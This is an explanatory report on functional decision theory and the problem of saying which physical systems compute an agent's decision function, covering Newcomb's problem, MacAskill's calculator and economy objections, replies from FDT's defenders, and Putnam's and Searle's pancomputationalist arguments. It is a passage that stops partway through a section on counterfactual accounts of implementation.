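# Mechanistic and semantic accounts of physical computation, and which systems share an agent's algorithm

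## Functional decision theory and the idea of implementing an algorithm

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that treats an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function, which other physical systems may also compute. It holds that she should choose the output that has the best consequences when every system computing the function produces it. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to the two standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory. To apply FDT, an agent needs to know which physical systems compute her function. Philosophers of computation usually say that a physical system "implements" the abstract computation it carries out, but they disagree about what implementation requires. If it requires only that the system's physical states can be mapped onto the steps of the computation, then almost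 any complex object implements almost any computation, and the agent would have to count rocks and pails of water among the systems that compute her function.

### Newcomb's problem and the twin

Robert Nozick published the first discussion of Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque. She may take only B or take both. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in B if the predictor expected her to take only B, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. The contents of the boxes will no longer change.

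Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent judges each act by how good it would be to learn that she had performed it. Learning that she had taken one box would make it 99% likely that B is full, for an expected $990,000, while learning that she had taken both would make it 99% likely that B is empty, for an expected $11,000. So she takes one box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she considers only what her act would cause, and it cannot change the contents of B, which were settled yesterday. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the chance that B is full, so she takes both.

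Newcomb's problem remains unsettled after fifty-seven years of argument, as the statistician Radford Neal remarks in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). Neal's answer depends on how the predictor works. The two theories already recommend different choices when the predictor is right slightly more than 50.05% of the time, and a predictor could plausibly reach that accuracy using statistical patterns in facts such as a person's age and grades. In that case, Neal argues, the agent should take both boxes. A nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the simulation would be conscious too, and the agent could not tell whether she was the person or the simulation. Neal holds that even CDT then favours taking one box.

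The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure without the predictor. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. A CDT agent defects because her choice has no effect on her twin's and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin defects for the same reason, so each gets $1,000. An FDT agent asks how the single course of reasoning that she and her twin both follow should conclude. If it concludes in favour of cooperation, both cooperate and each gets $1,000,000 rather than $1,000, so she cooperates.

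EDT also favours cooperation here, but FDT does not endorse every choice that would be good news. Suppose that a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, and that smoking itself is harmless. A simple version of EDT advises against smoking, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. The FDT agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the lesion, unlike a predictor, does not model her reasoning, and the whole theory depends on this difference.

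### The rule

Under CDT and FDT alike, an agent evaluates an option by changing one thing in her picture of the world and working out what else would change with it. The two theories differ over what she changes. In CDT it is her physical act:

$$\mathrm{CDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a\in\mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x\right)$$

In FDT it is the output of her decision function, and this is the paper's equation (4):

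$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a\in\mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}\left(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a\right)\right)$$

Here $P$ is the agent's probability distribution over ways the world might be, and $x$ is what she has observed. $G$ is a graph whose arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of acts open to her, $V$ is the utility of the outcome, $\mathbb{E}$ is its expected value, and argmax selects the act $a$ with the highest expected utility. The "do" operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recomputes everything downstream of that variable in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged.

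The underlined expression $\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})$ names a variable inside the agent's own model. It stands for whatever the FDT procedure returns on inputs $P$, $G$ and $x$. She can have this variable before she knows its value, much as someone can write "6288 + 1048" before doing the sum. The self-reference is harmless because a theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows how to build data structures that contain accurate descriptions of themselves.

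In Newcomb's problem, the FDT agent's graph has one arrow from this variable to her act and another to the prediction. Setting the variable to "one box" changes both, and the chance that B is full becomes 99%. Setting it to "two boxes" makes that chance 1%. The expected values are again $990,000 and $11,000, so she takes one box. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) summarizes the difference from CDT as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." The CDT agent varies her act, and her graph has no path from the act to the prediction, so the prediction stays the same.

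The variable stands for the value of a function at one particular input, so what counts as a copy depends on the input as well as the function. If a duplicate of the agent had different beliefs, it would run the same procedure on other inputs and might properly do something else. Soares and Levinstein therefore describe a twin who has the same psychology and state of knowledge as the agent.

The rule also requires the agent to imagine at least one impossible scenario. Logic determines a function's outputs, so a scenario in which the function gives a different output is as impossible as a world where 6288 + 1048 equals 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such scenarios, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

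### Subjunctive dependence

The two arrows in the FDT agent's graph represent what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. "When two physical systems are computing the same function," they write, the behaviours of both "subjunctively depend" upon that function. Their usual example is a pair of calculators, each computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other will show the same number, though not certain, since a cosmic ray might have struck a circuit. If neither calculator errs, the displays must match because the sum has only one correct answer.

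The calculators don't need to exchange signals or share a history to give the same answer. Two calculators on Earth probably share some engineering history, but Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine two on opposite sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. Their displays would still match. Levinstein and Soares (2020) say in the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* that implementations of the same function have identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons".

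Correlation is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the colour of one does not depend on the colour of the other. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different, so what she writes depends subjunctively on the output too, although she does no addition herself.

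The agent cannot use equation (4) to find out which things depend on her function, because the graph $G$ is one of its inputs. Pearl developed methods for inferring causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no counterpart for subjunctive dependence. They call this lack "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". In their examples, they draw arrows by hand where the story makes the dependence obvious. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), the agent has hypotheses about which other agents share functional subroutines with her, as AI systems built from one base model might, and weighs them like any other hypotheses. This allows her to be uncertain about the sharing, but does not explain what it is for two physical systems to share a subroutine.

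Yudkowsky and Soares also decline to say what a computation is. In a footnote they explain that they speak of decision-makers implementing a logical object only to simplify the exposition, and that they are agnostic about the metaphysical status of such objects. This is reasonable, since a theory of choice need not settle whether numbers exist. But it must distinguish the systems that compute the agent's function from those that do not, and agnosticism about abstract objects does not provide a way to do so.

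In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the predictor is "not literally implementing the same decision function as the agent". She has an accurate mental representation of it, so the agent has, in effect, a twin inside the predictor's mind. Elsewhere they allow the representation to be a computer simulation or a set of notes on scratch paper. A simulation might well compute the agent's function, but notes compute nothing until somebody works through them. The predictor also differs from the scribe in Paris, who waits for the output, because she has to make her prediction without it. Soares and Levinstein go further and infer from the predictor's accuracy that she must run an algorithm very highly correlated with the agent's. If Neal is right about statistical prediction, that inference is unwarranted for a moderately accurate predictor, who might know the agent's age and grades but nothing about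 how the agent reasons. Soares and Levinstein concede that a full statement of FDT would need a theory of similarity between algorithms, which they leave to future work.

### Functions, algorithms and automata

All three authors use "function" and "algorithm" interchangeably, though computer scientists distinguish them. A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs. The sorting function, for example, pairs every list with the same list in order. An algorithm is a procedure for computing the output from the input, and many different algorithms can compute the same function.

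Merge sort, for example, splits a list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the results. In *On founding the theory of algorithms*, Moschovakis (1998) proves that merging two sorted lists of lengths $m$ and $n$ takes at most $m+n-1$ comparisons, so merge sort needs at most 17 to sort eight items. Insertion sort, which puts each item in turn into its place among those already sorted, can need 28. Both always return the same sorted list. Whether two machines running these procedures are "doing the same thing" depends on whether the question is about the function or the algorithm. In his note *Computation versus program*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that two computations with the same output are equivalent in that sense, but that any other equivalence between them needs further argument.

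The choice makes a practical difference to FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their two calculators may differ in design, which suggests that sameness of function is enough. Yet they also describe the decision function as "a collection of rules and methods" for getting from beliefs and goals to an action, which sounds like an algorithm. On the looser reading, a machine that reached all the agent's decisions by a very different procedure would be an instance of her, meaning a physical system that computes her decision function. On the stricter reading it would not be, and FDT would need a standard for when two procedures are the same. There may be no sharp standard. In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that algorithms can't be defined as classes of equivalent programs, because no equivalence relation on programs yields the right classes.

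An automaton is more definite than either. In the simplest case, it consists of a finite set of states and a transition function that determines which state follows which. For example, an automaton might have two states, 0 and 1, each of which leads to the other. Started in 0, it runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. Theories of implementation often begin with automata because one can compare an automaton's sequence of states, step by step, with the successive states of a physical system.

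So far this is all mathematics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls abstract computation, as opposed to the concrete computation that happens in laptops and, perhaps, in brains. One can prove theorems about the two-state automaton without asking whether anything in the world behaves like it. But saying that a particular circuit is such an automaton makes a claim about the circuit, and the mathematical theory of computation doesn't explain what would make that claim true. *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that philosophers still need such an explanation whether they take automata to be abstract objects or descriptions, so the agnosticism in Yudkowsky and Soares's footnote doesn't resolve the difficulty.

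Any account of implementation should allow different materials to perform the same computation. An engineer could build the two-state automaton from a relay, a transistor circuit or a set of cogs. Philosophers call this multiple realisation, and it became famous through Hilary Putnam's argument that mental states cannot simply be brain states, since creatures with very different brains might share them. FDT depends on it heavily. Soares and Levinstein argue that, because algorithms are multiply realisable, "your decision procedure is not local to your own mind". If only human brains could implement a person's decision function, a computer simulation could never be an instance of her. But if the material does not matter, something else has to limit the number of her instances.

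### Whether a system computes, and what it computes

A theory of physical computation has two tasks, as *Implementation as Resemblance* (2020) explains. The first is to say what distinguishes systems that compute, such as laptops, from systems that do not, such as rocks. The second, called computational individuation, is to say what makes two computing systems compute the same thing. Failing at the first task is different from failing at the second, and the conference paper *Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* criticizes philosophers for often conflating the two.

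FDT needs computational individuation, a way to distinguish which function a system computes. The theory stipulates that its agent computes, and the agent wants to know which other systems compute the same function. An account on which rocks and hurricanes don't compute would rule out some candidates, but every laptop and brain would remain. It would matter little if rocks did compute, as long as they didn't compute the agent's decision function. But the theory would fail if there were no fact about which function a given system computes, which is essentially the philosopher William MacAskill's objection to it.

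## The objection that no fact settles which systems run the agent's algorithm

In section VI of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an informal note posted on LessWrong in 2019, MacAskill claims that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. If he is right, there is also no objective fact about which correlations an FDT agent should take into account and which she should ignore as "mere correlations".

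He gives two arguments for this and doesn't signal when he moves from one to the other. The first is that the interpretation of a physical process is arbitrary. The second is that, on the usual accounts of computation, far too many things are instances of the agent. The arguments need separate treatment because some replies to the first only increase the number of instances.

### The calculators

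The argument from interpretation has three premises:

1. In Newcomb's problem, FDT recommends taking one box only if the predictor ran the agent's algorithm or a representation of it.
2. Which algorithm a process runs depends on how someone interprets its inputs and outputs.
3. No interpretation is the correct one, so any choice between them is arbitrary.

It would follow that FDT recommends one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another, with nothing to decide between them.

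MacAskill supports the second and third premises with a pair of calculators. One is ordinary. The other, from a foreign land, is identical except that it shows a minus sign before a result wherever the ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. Given 6288 + 1048, it displays –7336. If the minus sign means the same there as elsewhere, the foreign calculator works out the sum and returns its negative, so the two calculators run different algorithms. But if the foreigners put a minus sign before positive results and leave negative ones unmarked, both calculators add and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is nothing further to find out: "all we have, in these two calculators, are just two physical processes".

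The foreign calculator is an adder if the foreigners reverse the minus sign on the display but not on the keys. If they reversed it everywhere, someone who typed 6288 + 1048 would be adding two negative numbers, and the display would show what the foreigners read as a positive number. The device would still return the negative of the sum. Requiring a symbol to mean the same thing wherever it occurs would therefore settle this case, but not the case of multiplication, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. A calculator that multiplies on our reading would return the negative of the product for people who reversed the minus sign everywhere.

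| How the foreigners read the minus sign | What the device does with 6288 + 1048, showing –7336 | What it does with 2 × 3, showing –6 |
|---|---|---|
| As usual | Returns the negative of the sum | Returns the negative of the product |
| Reversed on the display only | Adds | Multiplies |
| Reversed on keys and display | Returns the negative of the sum | Multiplies |

So even a single convention, applied throughout, leaves two answers to the question of whether the device multiplies.

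Even if no fact settles which systems run the agent's algorithm, FDT can still give definite advice in simple cases. Suppose the predictor's computer prints "two boxes" when the simulated agent takes one, and "one box" when the simulated agent takes both. The predictor knows this, so she fills box B when she reads "two boxes". One interpreter holds that the computer runs the agent's function in an odd notation, and another holds that it runs the opposite function. If the agent's function returns "one box", the computer almost certainly prints "two boxes" and B is full. If it returns "two boxes", B is almost certainly empty. The agent's expected winnings are the same as in the original problem on either description, so she takes one box.

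Yudkowsky and Soares already allow for this kind of dependence, since what the scribe in Paris writes depends on a function she does not compute. MacAskill says in passing that he expects his difficulty to extend to any account of how one algorithm's output depends on another's, but he doesn't argue for this. Exchanging two labels renames one of the outputs without breaking the link between them. The calculators would threaten FDT if some reinterpretation did break that link. Devices like those the philosopher Oron Shagrir describes are better candidates for this, because grouping their physical states differently yields a different computation.

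### The economy

MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to answer him with a theory of physical computation, and he calls this their best response. But he thinks that nearly every such theory would land them in a new difficulty:

1. According to almost all accounts, a process runs an algorithm if some mapping takes its physical states to the algorithm's states.
2. Many mappings can exist for one process, so very many processes run very many algorithms at once.
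3. One of those processes might be part of the US economy, and one of its algorithms might be the agent's.
4. To evaluate an option, an FDT agent imagines a world in which her algorithm returns that option, and in that world everything else that runs the algorithm returns it too.

So when she imagines taking one box, the economy changes along with the prediction. That will probably change the value of the imagined world, even though the economy has nothing to do with her choice.

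Soares and Levinstein endorse the fourth premise, writing that in the scenarios an FDT agent imagines, "all instantiations of that function will counterfactually co-vary". The sums at stake could also outweigh everything else. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, and a hundredth of one percent of that is $3 billion, or three thousand times what box B can hold. An agent who cared about the national income would have to choose her boxes according to which economic state the mapping happened to pair with each answer.

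Unlike the calculator example, this one doesn't depend on missing facts. Someone who accepts every mapping has a definite view, which is that nearly all systems run the agent's algorithm. How alarming that is depends on how easy it is to find a mapping. MacAskill imagines that part of the economy "just happened to be isomorphic" to the algorithm, meaning that it has the same structure, state for state and step for step. This coincidence would be extremely unlikely if the match had to extend to everything the agent would do on other inputs, but it is guaranteed if any pairing of successive states is enough. Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton.

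### Replies from FDT's defenders

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment beneath MacAskill's critique that the two calculators "are clearly isomorphic", and that this is all FDT needs, so nobody has to decide whether they run the *same* algorithm. If the agent's simulation speaks French, she should compare a world where she takes one box and it outputs "une boîte" with a world where she takes two and it outputs "deux boîtes", and she will prefer the first. Armstrong says she should translate this way because this interpretation is the one relevant to the problem. The agent and her simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, and those differences would matter too if the payoffs depended on them.

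This deals with the calculators, because a change of notation leaves their outputs linked. It doesn't deal with the economy, which is stipulated to be isomorphic to the agent's algorithm. Relevance doesn't exclude the economy either, since its state matters much more to most people than a simulation's power consumption. Armstrong could say that only interpretations relevant to how the predictor made her prediction count, but that helps only in cases that already specify a predictor. An agent who has to work out which systems depend on her decision can't start by ruling some out.

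Heighn, who has defended FDT in several posts on LessWrong, took a stricter line in 2022. Heighn points out that FDT concerns functions rather than algorithms, so it need not matter which method a machine uses to sort a list. Heighn accepts that MacAskill's question still arises for functions, but answers that the two calculators compute different ones, because one takes "2 + 2" to "4" and the other takes it to "–4". Different people can interpret a display differently, Heighn argues, but the properties of a device can't depend on who is looking at it.

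Judging functions by the marks on the display gives a definite answer, but the standard is very strict. The alien calculator that Yudkowsky and Soares place on the far side of the universe presumably doesn't use Arabic numerals, so by this standard it would not compute the same function as a human calculator. The French-speaking simulation would not compute the agent's function either.

Heighn argues that the foreign calculator and the ordinary one still depend on a shared function. The foreign calculator has to compute that 2 + 2 is 4 before it can put a minus sign in front, so it uses the ordinary calculator's function as a part. Heighn would treat a device that always adds 1 to the right answer the same way. One reader objected that the argument works equally well in reverse, since the ordinary calculator might compute –4 and then drop the sign. Another replied that the direction doesn't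 matter for FDT, which requires only a reliable relation between the two outputs.

Heighn's suggestion may be right, but it depends on what counts as a part. One could describe a machine that multiplies 3 by 5 as adding them to get 8, then adding a correction of 7. A suitable correction turns any numerical function into any other, so if such descriptions were enough, every calculating machine would contain an adder and depend on addition. The suggestion works only if the part is a real component, such as a circuit that an engineer could find and remove. But then we need to explain what makes that circuit an adder, which is MacAskill's question again, now about the part. Heighn also holds that there is a right way to read the output of the predictor's simulation, given that the simulation depends on the agent's function. But the reading was meant to establish whether the simulation depends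 on her function.

Abram Demski, who worked on decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, commented on a draft of MacAskill's note. Most of his comments defend FDT vigorously, but he agrees with MacAskill about the economy. He calls the profusion of algorithms "one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account" and says that a successful account should not have this property.

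MacAskill denies that any fact settles which computations a physical system runs. Demski argues that FDT is not the only view that needs such a fact. Many people believe that whether an organism suffers depends on which computations are going on in it, and that belief needs the fact too. This makes MacAskill's position harder to accept but doesn't refute it, because a philosopher might be willing to give up the computational view of the mind. Putnam used his proof against a view of that kind. Demski also suggests that the imagined worlds FDT requires might be subjective, as a Bayesian's probabilities are, though he admits that an extra source of indeterminacy is a drawback.

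### The debate in 2026

The dispute revived in June 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* and cross-posted it to LessWrong. He quotes MacAskill on the calculators and the economy, and adds that an FDT agent can't identify a shared algorithm just by checking whether two systems always produce the same output, since the theory separates shared algorithms from mere correlation. He also expects any rule for when two systems share an algorithm to have bizarre consequences for unrelated systems that happen to be isomorphic.

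A new case involves two people who are psychologically identical until they meet in a prisoner's dilemma, where one defects. It seems that the second should defect too. If she does, both act the same way, so they run the same algorithm and she should cooperate. But if she cooperates, they act differently, so they run different algorithms and she should defect. This circle depends on letting the final act decide whether they share an algorithm. If they are exact, deterministic duplicates with the same information, they can't act differently, and the case is impossible. If they act differently because something disturbs one of their brains, they may still share a function that one of them failed to carry out. Deciding whether they do requires a standard for what counts as an error, which behaviour alone can't provide.

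One commenter on LessWrong answered that MacAskill's calculators do run the same algorithm, because knowing what one of them outputs helps you work out what the other outputs. Taken alone, this test is too lax. Knowing that someone smokes helps you work out whether she has the lesion, and FDT is supposed to ignore that connection. But the commenter had proof in mind rather than statistics, and gave an example. An agent sits in a red room and her twin in a blue one. Her program is in the language C. His is in "c", which is C with capital and small letters exchanged. She reasons as follows:

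1. Suppose that FDT cooperates in my situation. Then there is a sequence of computational steps by which it does so.
2. Exchange "red" and "blue" throughout that sequence. The result is still a legitimate computation, so FDT also cooperates for someone in a blue room whose twin is in a red one.
3. Translating a program from C into c never changes what it does. So my twin cooperates.

The same reasoning shows that if she defects, he defects. Mutual cooperation is better, so she cooperates. She has not relied on any record of how twins behave, and the change of notation made no difference.

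The underlying idea, that dependence is a matter of what the agent can infer, also handles the case of the economy rather well. Someone can pair economic states with the agent's answers only by knowing both what the economy did and what her function returned. Had the function returned something else, the same economic state could have been paired with that instead, so nobody learns anything about the economy from her answer. The proof itself covers less, because it starts from two programs and assumes that the twin is running his. No proof about programs can remove MacAskill's doubt that any fact makes a physical process run one program rather than another.

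In the comments on the blog itself, one reader proposed David Chalmers's account of implementation, which requires the system's parts to match the parts of the computation. The reader held that on this account the two calculators run one algorithm under different labels. Bentham's Bulldog replied "sure" and returned to the example of the economy. The reader doubted that anything resembling a brain's algorithm occurs there, and Bentham's Bulldog answered, "Yes but if it was!" The reader then agreed that if the economy did contain what amounted to a full simulation of your brain, your decisions would bear on it slightly. This seems right, provided that Chalmers's account really does require that much structure, because the match would then be a real feature of the economy, however strange, and not a product of how someone chose to describe it.

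Other defenders accepted more of the objection. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, posted in July 2026, concedes that FDT may be underdefined and proposes replacing it with properly defined variants.

### Five requirements

None of the participants lists what a rule for identifying instances would have to do. The five requirements below are this report's own, drawn from the arguments above.

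- *Exclusion.* A system does not become an instance merely because someone can map its states onto the agent's function.
- *Inclusion.* Twins of a different build count, and so do accurate predictors, at least when their accuracy comes from following the agent's reasoning.
- *Determinacy.* There is one answer to the question of which function a system computes, or one answer up to relabelling, which means exchanging the symbols while leaving the physical states grouped as they were.
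- *Independence.* One can apply the rule to a case without first deciding what the agent ought to do in it.
- *Error.* The rule separates an instance that malfunctions from a system that computes some other function.

A criterion for which systems run the agent's algorithm must exclude some systems and include others, and these requirements conflict. If any mapping is enough, the economy counts along with the alien calculator and the French-speaking simulation. Requiring the marks on the display to match excludes the economy, but also the alien calculator. The determinacy required is weaker than MacAskill's argument might suggest. His calculators are compatible with it, because an agent who knows how two outputs are related does not need to settle what the minus sign means.

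FDT must allow a system to run the agent's algorithm and still make errors, because otherwise no system would run it. Every real calculator eventually wears out, and even a new one cannot handle sufficiently large numbers. If computing addition meant always returning the right sum, no calculator would compute addition, and no brain, including the agent's own, would compute the agent's decision function. If each device instead computed whatever function fit its actual behaviour, a calculator that showed 7337 after a cosmic ray struck it would be correctly computing a different function. The agent could then never describe a twin as running her algorithm but making a mistake.

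Independence conflicts with a remark by MacAskill. He writes that the best response open to Yudkowsky and Soares is a compelling account of when two processes run the same algorithm "that gives them the answers they want". This is a fair description of what they need, since one-boxing is a large part of FDT's appeal, and an account on which simulations never counted as instances of the agent's algorithm would leave the theory with little to recommend it. But an agent consults FDT to find out whether to take one box. If she can classify the predictor's simulation only by asking which classification would favour one-boxing, she must already know the answer. Armstrong's appeal to the interpretation "relevant to the problem at hand" risks the same circularity whenever the problem doesn't make the relevant interpretation obvious.

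The two demands can be reconciled up to a point. We can properly test an account of computation against cases, and should reject one that implies pocket calculators do not calculate. But the cases should be about computing, not about Newcomb's problem. FDT would gain real support if an account developed to explain what laptops and brains do turned out to imply that accurate simulations of an agent are instances of her, but none if the account had been adjusted to give the right answer in Newcomb's problem. Most philosophers who have written about implementation were thinking of computers and brains and had no stake in Newcomb's problem, so their accounts at least start out independent, though for the same reason they are not guaranteed to give the answers FDT requires.

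## Unlimited pancomputationalism

MacAskill's example of the economy relies on the simple mapping account of implementation. This account leads to unlimited pancomputationalism, the thesis that every sufficiently complex physical system performs every computation, or at least a vast range of unrelated ones.

### The simple mapping account

Putnam proposed the account in the 1960s, long before he turned it against the computational view of the mind. It holds that a physical system implements a computation if and only if two conditions are met:

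1. There is a mapping $f$ from the system's physical states, or from groups of them, to the states of the computation.
2. Whenever the system is in a physical state that $f$ maps to $s_1$, and the computation's rules lead from $s_1$ to $s_2$, the system next goes into a physical state that $f$ maps to $s_2$.

The first condition has to allow groups because a rock can have any temperature within a range, while an automaton has only a few states. Someone must therefore sort the temperatures into groups, and neither condition limits how. The second condition is also easy to meet, because one state only has to follow the other, even if by accident.

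This leniency can be useful. Paul Schweizer (2019) observes in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account* that computer scientists model parking-ticket dispensers and traffic-light controllers as automata without asking what the designers intended or how the devices work inside.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a rock warming in the morning sun to show how easily a system can satisfy the simple mapping account. The rock's temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the states 0, 1, 0, 1 during this period. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it goes through the same sequence if its output returns as its next input. On the simple mapping account, the rock therefore implements a NOT gate with feedback.

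### Putnam's argument

The idea that ordinary objects might run elaborate programs is older than Putnam's proof. In 1981, William Lycan published an example suggested by Ian Hinckfuss, a pail of water. Lycan wrote that so much goes on among the molecules that the pail might "simply by chance" realise a human program for a short time. Putnam's theorem, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), is that every ordinary open system, meaning one that outside influences can reach, implements every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs, without any need for chance.

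*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) reconstructs Putnam's proof using his example of an automaton that alternates between states A and B from 12:00 to 12:07.

1. Divide the interval into as many stages as the run has steps, which here means seven stages of one minute.
2. Take all the complete physical conditions that the rock passes through in the first minute and call that set $s_1$. Do the same for the second minute, and so on up to $s_7$. The sets don't overlap, because Putnam argues that an open system never returns to exactly the same condition. Radiation from natural clocks keeps altering it.
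3. Join the stages that are to count as A into one "either-or" state, or disjunction, and join the others into another:

$$a = s_1 \lor s_3 \lor s_5 \lor s_7, \qquad b = s_2 \lor s_4 \lor s_6$$

4. Map $a$ to A and $b$ to B, and read off the transitions. The rock goes through $a, b, a, b, a, b, a$, as the automaton requires.

The same seven minutes serve equally well for a different automaton, such as one that cycles through three states.

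| Stage of the rock | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ | $s_5$ | $s_6$ | $s_7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
| Three-state automaton | C | D | E | C | D | E | C |

Some critics object that states such as $a$ change with time. Chalmers answers that Putnam uses the clock only to pick them out. The state $a$ is a fixed set of conditions, and the rock could in principle be in one of them at any hour. Others object that the states are unnatural. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection either, because he doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural states could rule them out. The proof uses strikingly little physics. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, points out that arguments of this kind depend on how many states a system has, not on what the states are like or how they interact.

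Putnam's theorem can be extended to an agent's deliberation, even though her decision function has inputs. Once her beliefs, her graph and her observations are settled, her deliberation is a single sequence of steps that ends in an answer, and Putnam's method works on any such sequence. While she thinks about Newcomb's boxes, someone could pair the successive states of a nearby rock with the steps of her reasoning, ending with the answer "one box".

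### Inputs and outputs

Putnam's claim that a rock implements every automaton covers only automata without inputs and outputs. He accepted that inputs and outputs, unlike inner states, can't be mapped at will. His result for automata that have them is weaker. It says that a system implements every automaton that shares its input-output behaviour, whatever happens inside the system.

Chalmers compares two machines. One outputs 0 whatever number it receives. The other calculates whether the number is prime, but outputs 0 at each step and again at the end, whatever the result. The two behave identically, so by Putnam's result anything that implements the first also implements the second. Putnam concluded that functionalism, which identifies mental states by their place in an inner organisation, "would imply behaviorism", which looks only at dispositions to behave. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation,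 cognition* explains that an object with human inputs and outputs would realise every algorithm that could connect them.

This matters much less to someone who cares only about which function a system computes. If every sorting machine implements both merge sort and insertion sort, it still computes the sorting function. An FDT agent who counts instances by function already meant to include every system that gives the same answers as she does to the same inputs, and rocks and pails don't give those answers. It is a problem for someone who cares about algorithms, because it undermines explanations that depend on which algorithm a system uses. Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a laptop that takes time proportional to $n^2$ to sort $n$ digits. If the laptop implements both selection sort and merge sort, we can't explain its running time by saying that it uses selection sort and not merge sort,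 which needs time proportional to only $n \log n$.

Even an agent who cares only about functions can exclude the rock only if something fixes what counts as an input or an output. Shagrir notes that if inputs and outputs are merely functional roles, one can treat them much like inner states, and Putnam's proof extends to them more naturally. The predictor's simulation raises this difficulty because it has no eyes or hands. Its view of the boxes and its choice are both patterns in a computer's memory. If the agent requires human organs, she excludes the simulation, but if she accepts any state that someone labels "sees two boxes" or "takes one", she must count the rock as an instance too.

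### Searle's observer

Putnam's argument often appears alongside one from John Searle, who said in a 1990 lecture that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. His reason was that some pattern of molecular movement in the wall has the same structure as the program. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) thought a better definition of computation could probably block this result. His more fundamental claim was that a system computes only relative to an observer. He argued that zeros and ones are not physical features like mass, and that computational states are "assigned to the physics" by someone who interprets it.

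Putnam's proof doesn't depend on an observer, because the mappings exist whether or not anyone thinks of them. It shows that too many systems satisfy a particular definition, so a stricter definition might defeat it, but it wouldn't help against Searle's argument. MacAskill's two arguments differ in a similar way, with the calculator argument closer to Searle's and the economy argument closer to Putnam's.

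Searle compares computers to chairs. We might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but they would function as chairs only for people who used or regarded them that way. Similarly, he grants that we could discover a pattern of events in a brain that matched a run of a text editor. This concession helps FDT considerably, because the agent doesn't need the predictor's brain to be a computer in a sense that requires a user. If events in that brain reliably follow the pattern of her reasoning, the prediction will match her choice whether or not anybody interprets those events. Putnam's argument threatens her more, because the simple mapping account implies that every rock contains every such pattern.

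### Mappings made after the fact

Copeland (1996), in *What is computation?*, describes the task as separating standard from nonstandard models of computation. He argues that Putnam's mappings are illegitimate because they are constructed after the fact. Someone giving a genuine computational description starts with the physical system, labels its states and transitions, and then keeps those labels fixed while the machine produces further results. Putnam instead starts with the automaton's run and defines the rock's states to match it.

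Anyone who types 6288 + 1048 into a calculator can read the sum off the display, but to label a rock's stages as a run of the same calculation, she would already have to know every step, including the result, 7336. The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes a similar point with a list of consecutive integers. If integer N stands for step N, the list "implements" any computation, but whoever wrote the mapping has done all the computing.

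Still, a mapping can be legitimate even if it is made after the fact. An engineer who found an unfamiliar calculating machine might work out how to read it from old printouts, and if her decoding also worked on the next sum, she would have discovered something about the machine. The rock's labels fail this test because they don't cover any state after the seven minutes end.

### What would have happened otherwise

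Copeland and Chalmers also object that Putnam's mappings cover only what actually happened. They leave out, for example, that the rock would cool if it were at temperature T in the evening. Chalmers therefore reads the second condition as a "strong conditional", meaning that if the system were in a state mapped to A, however it got there, it would go into a state mapped to B.

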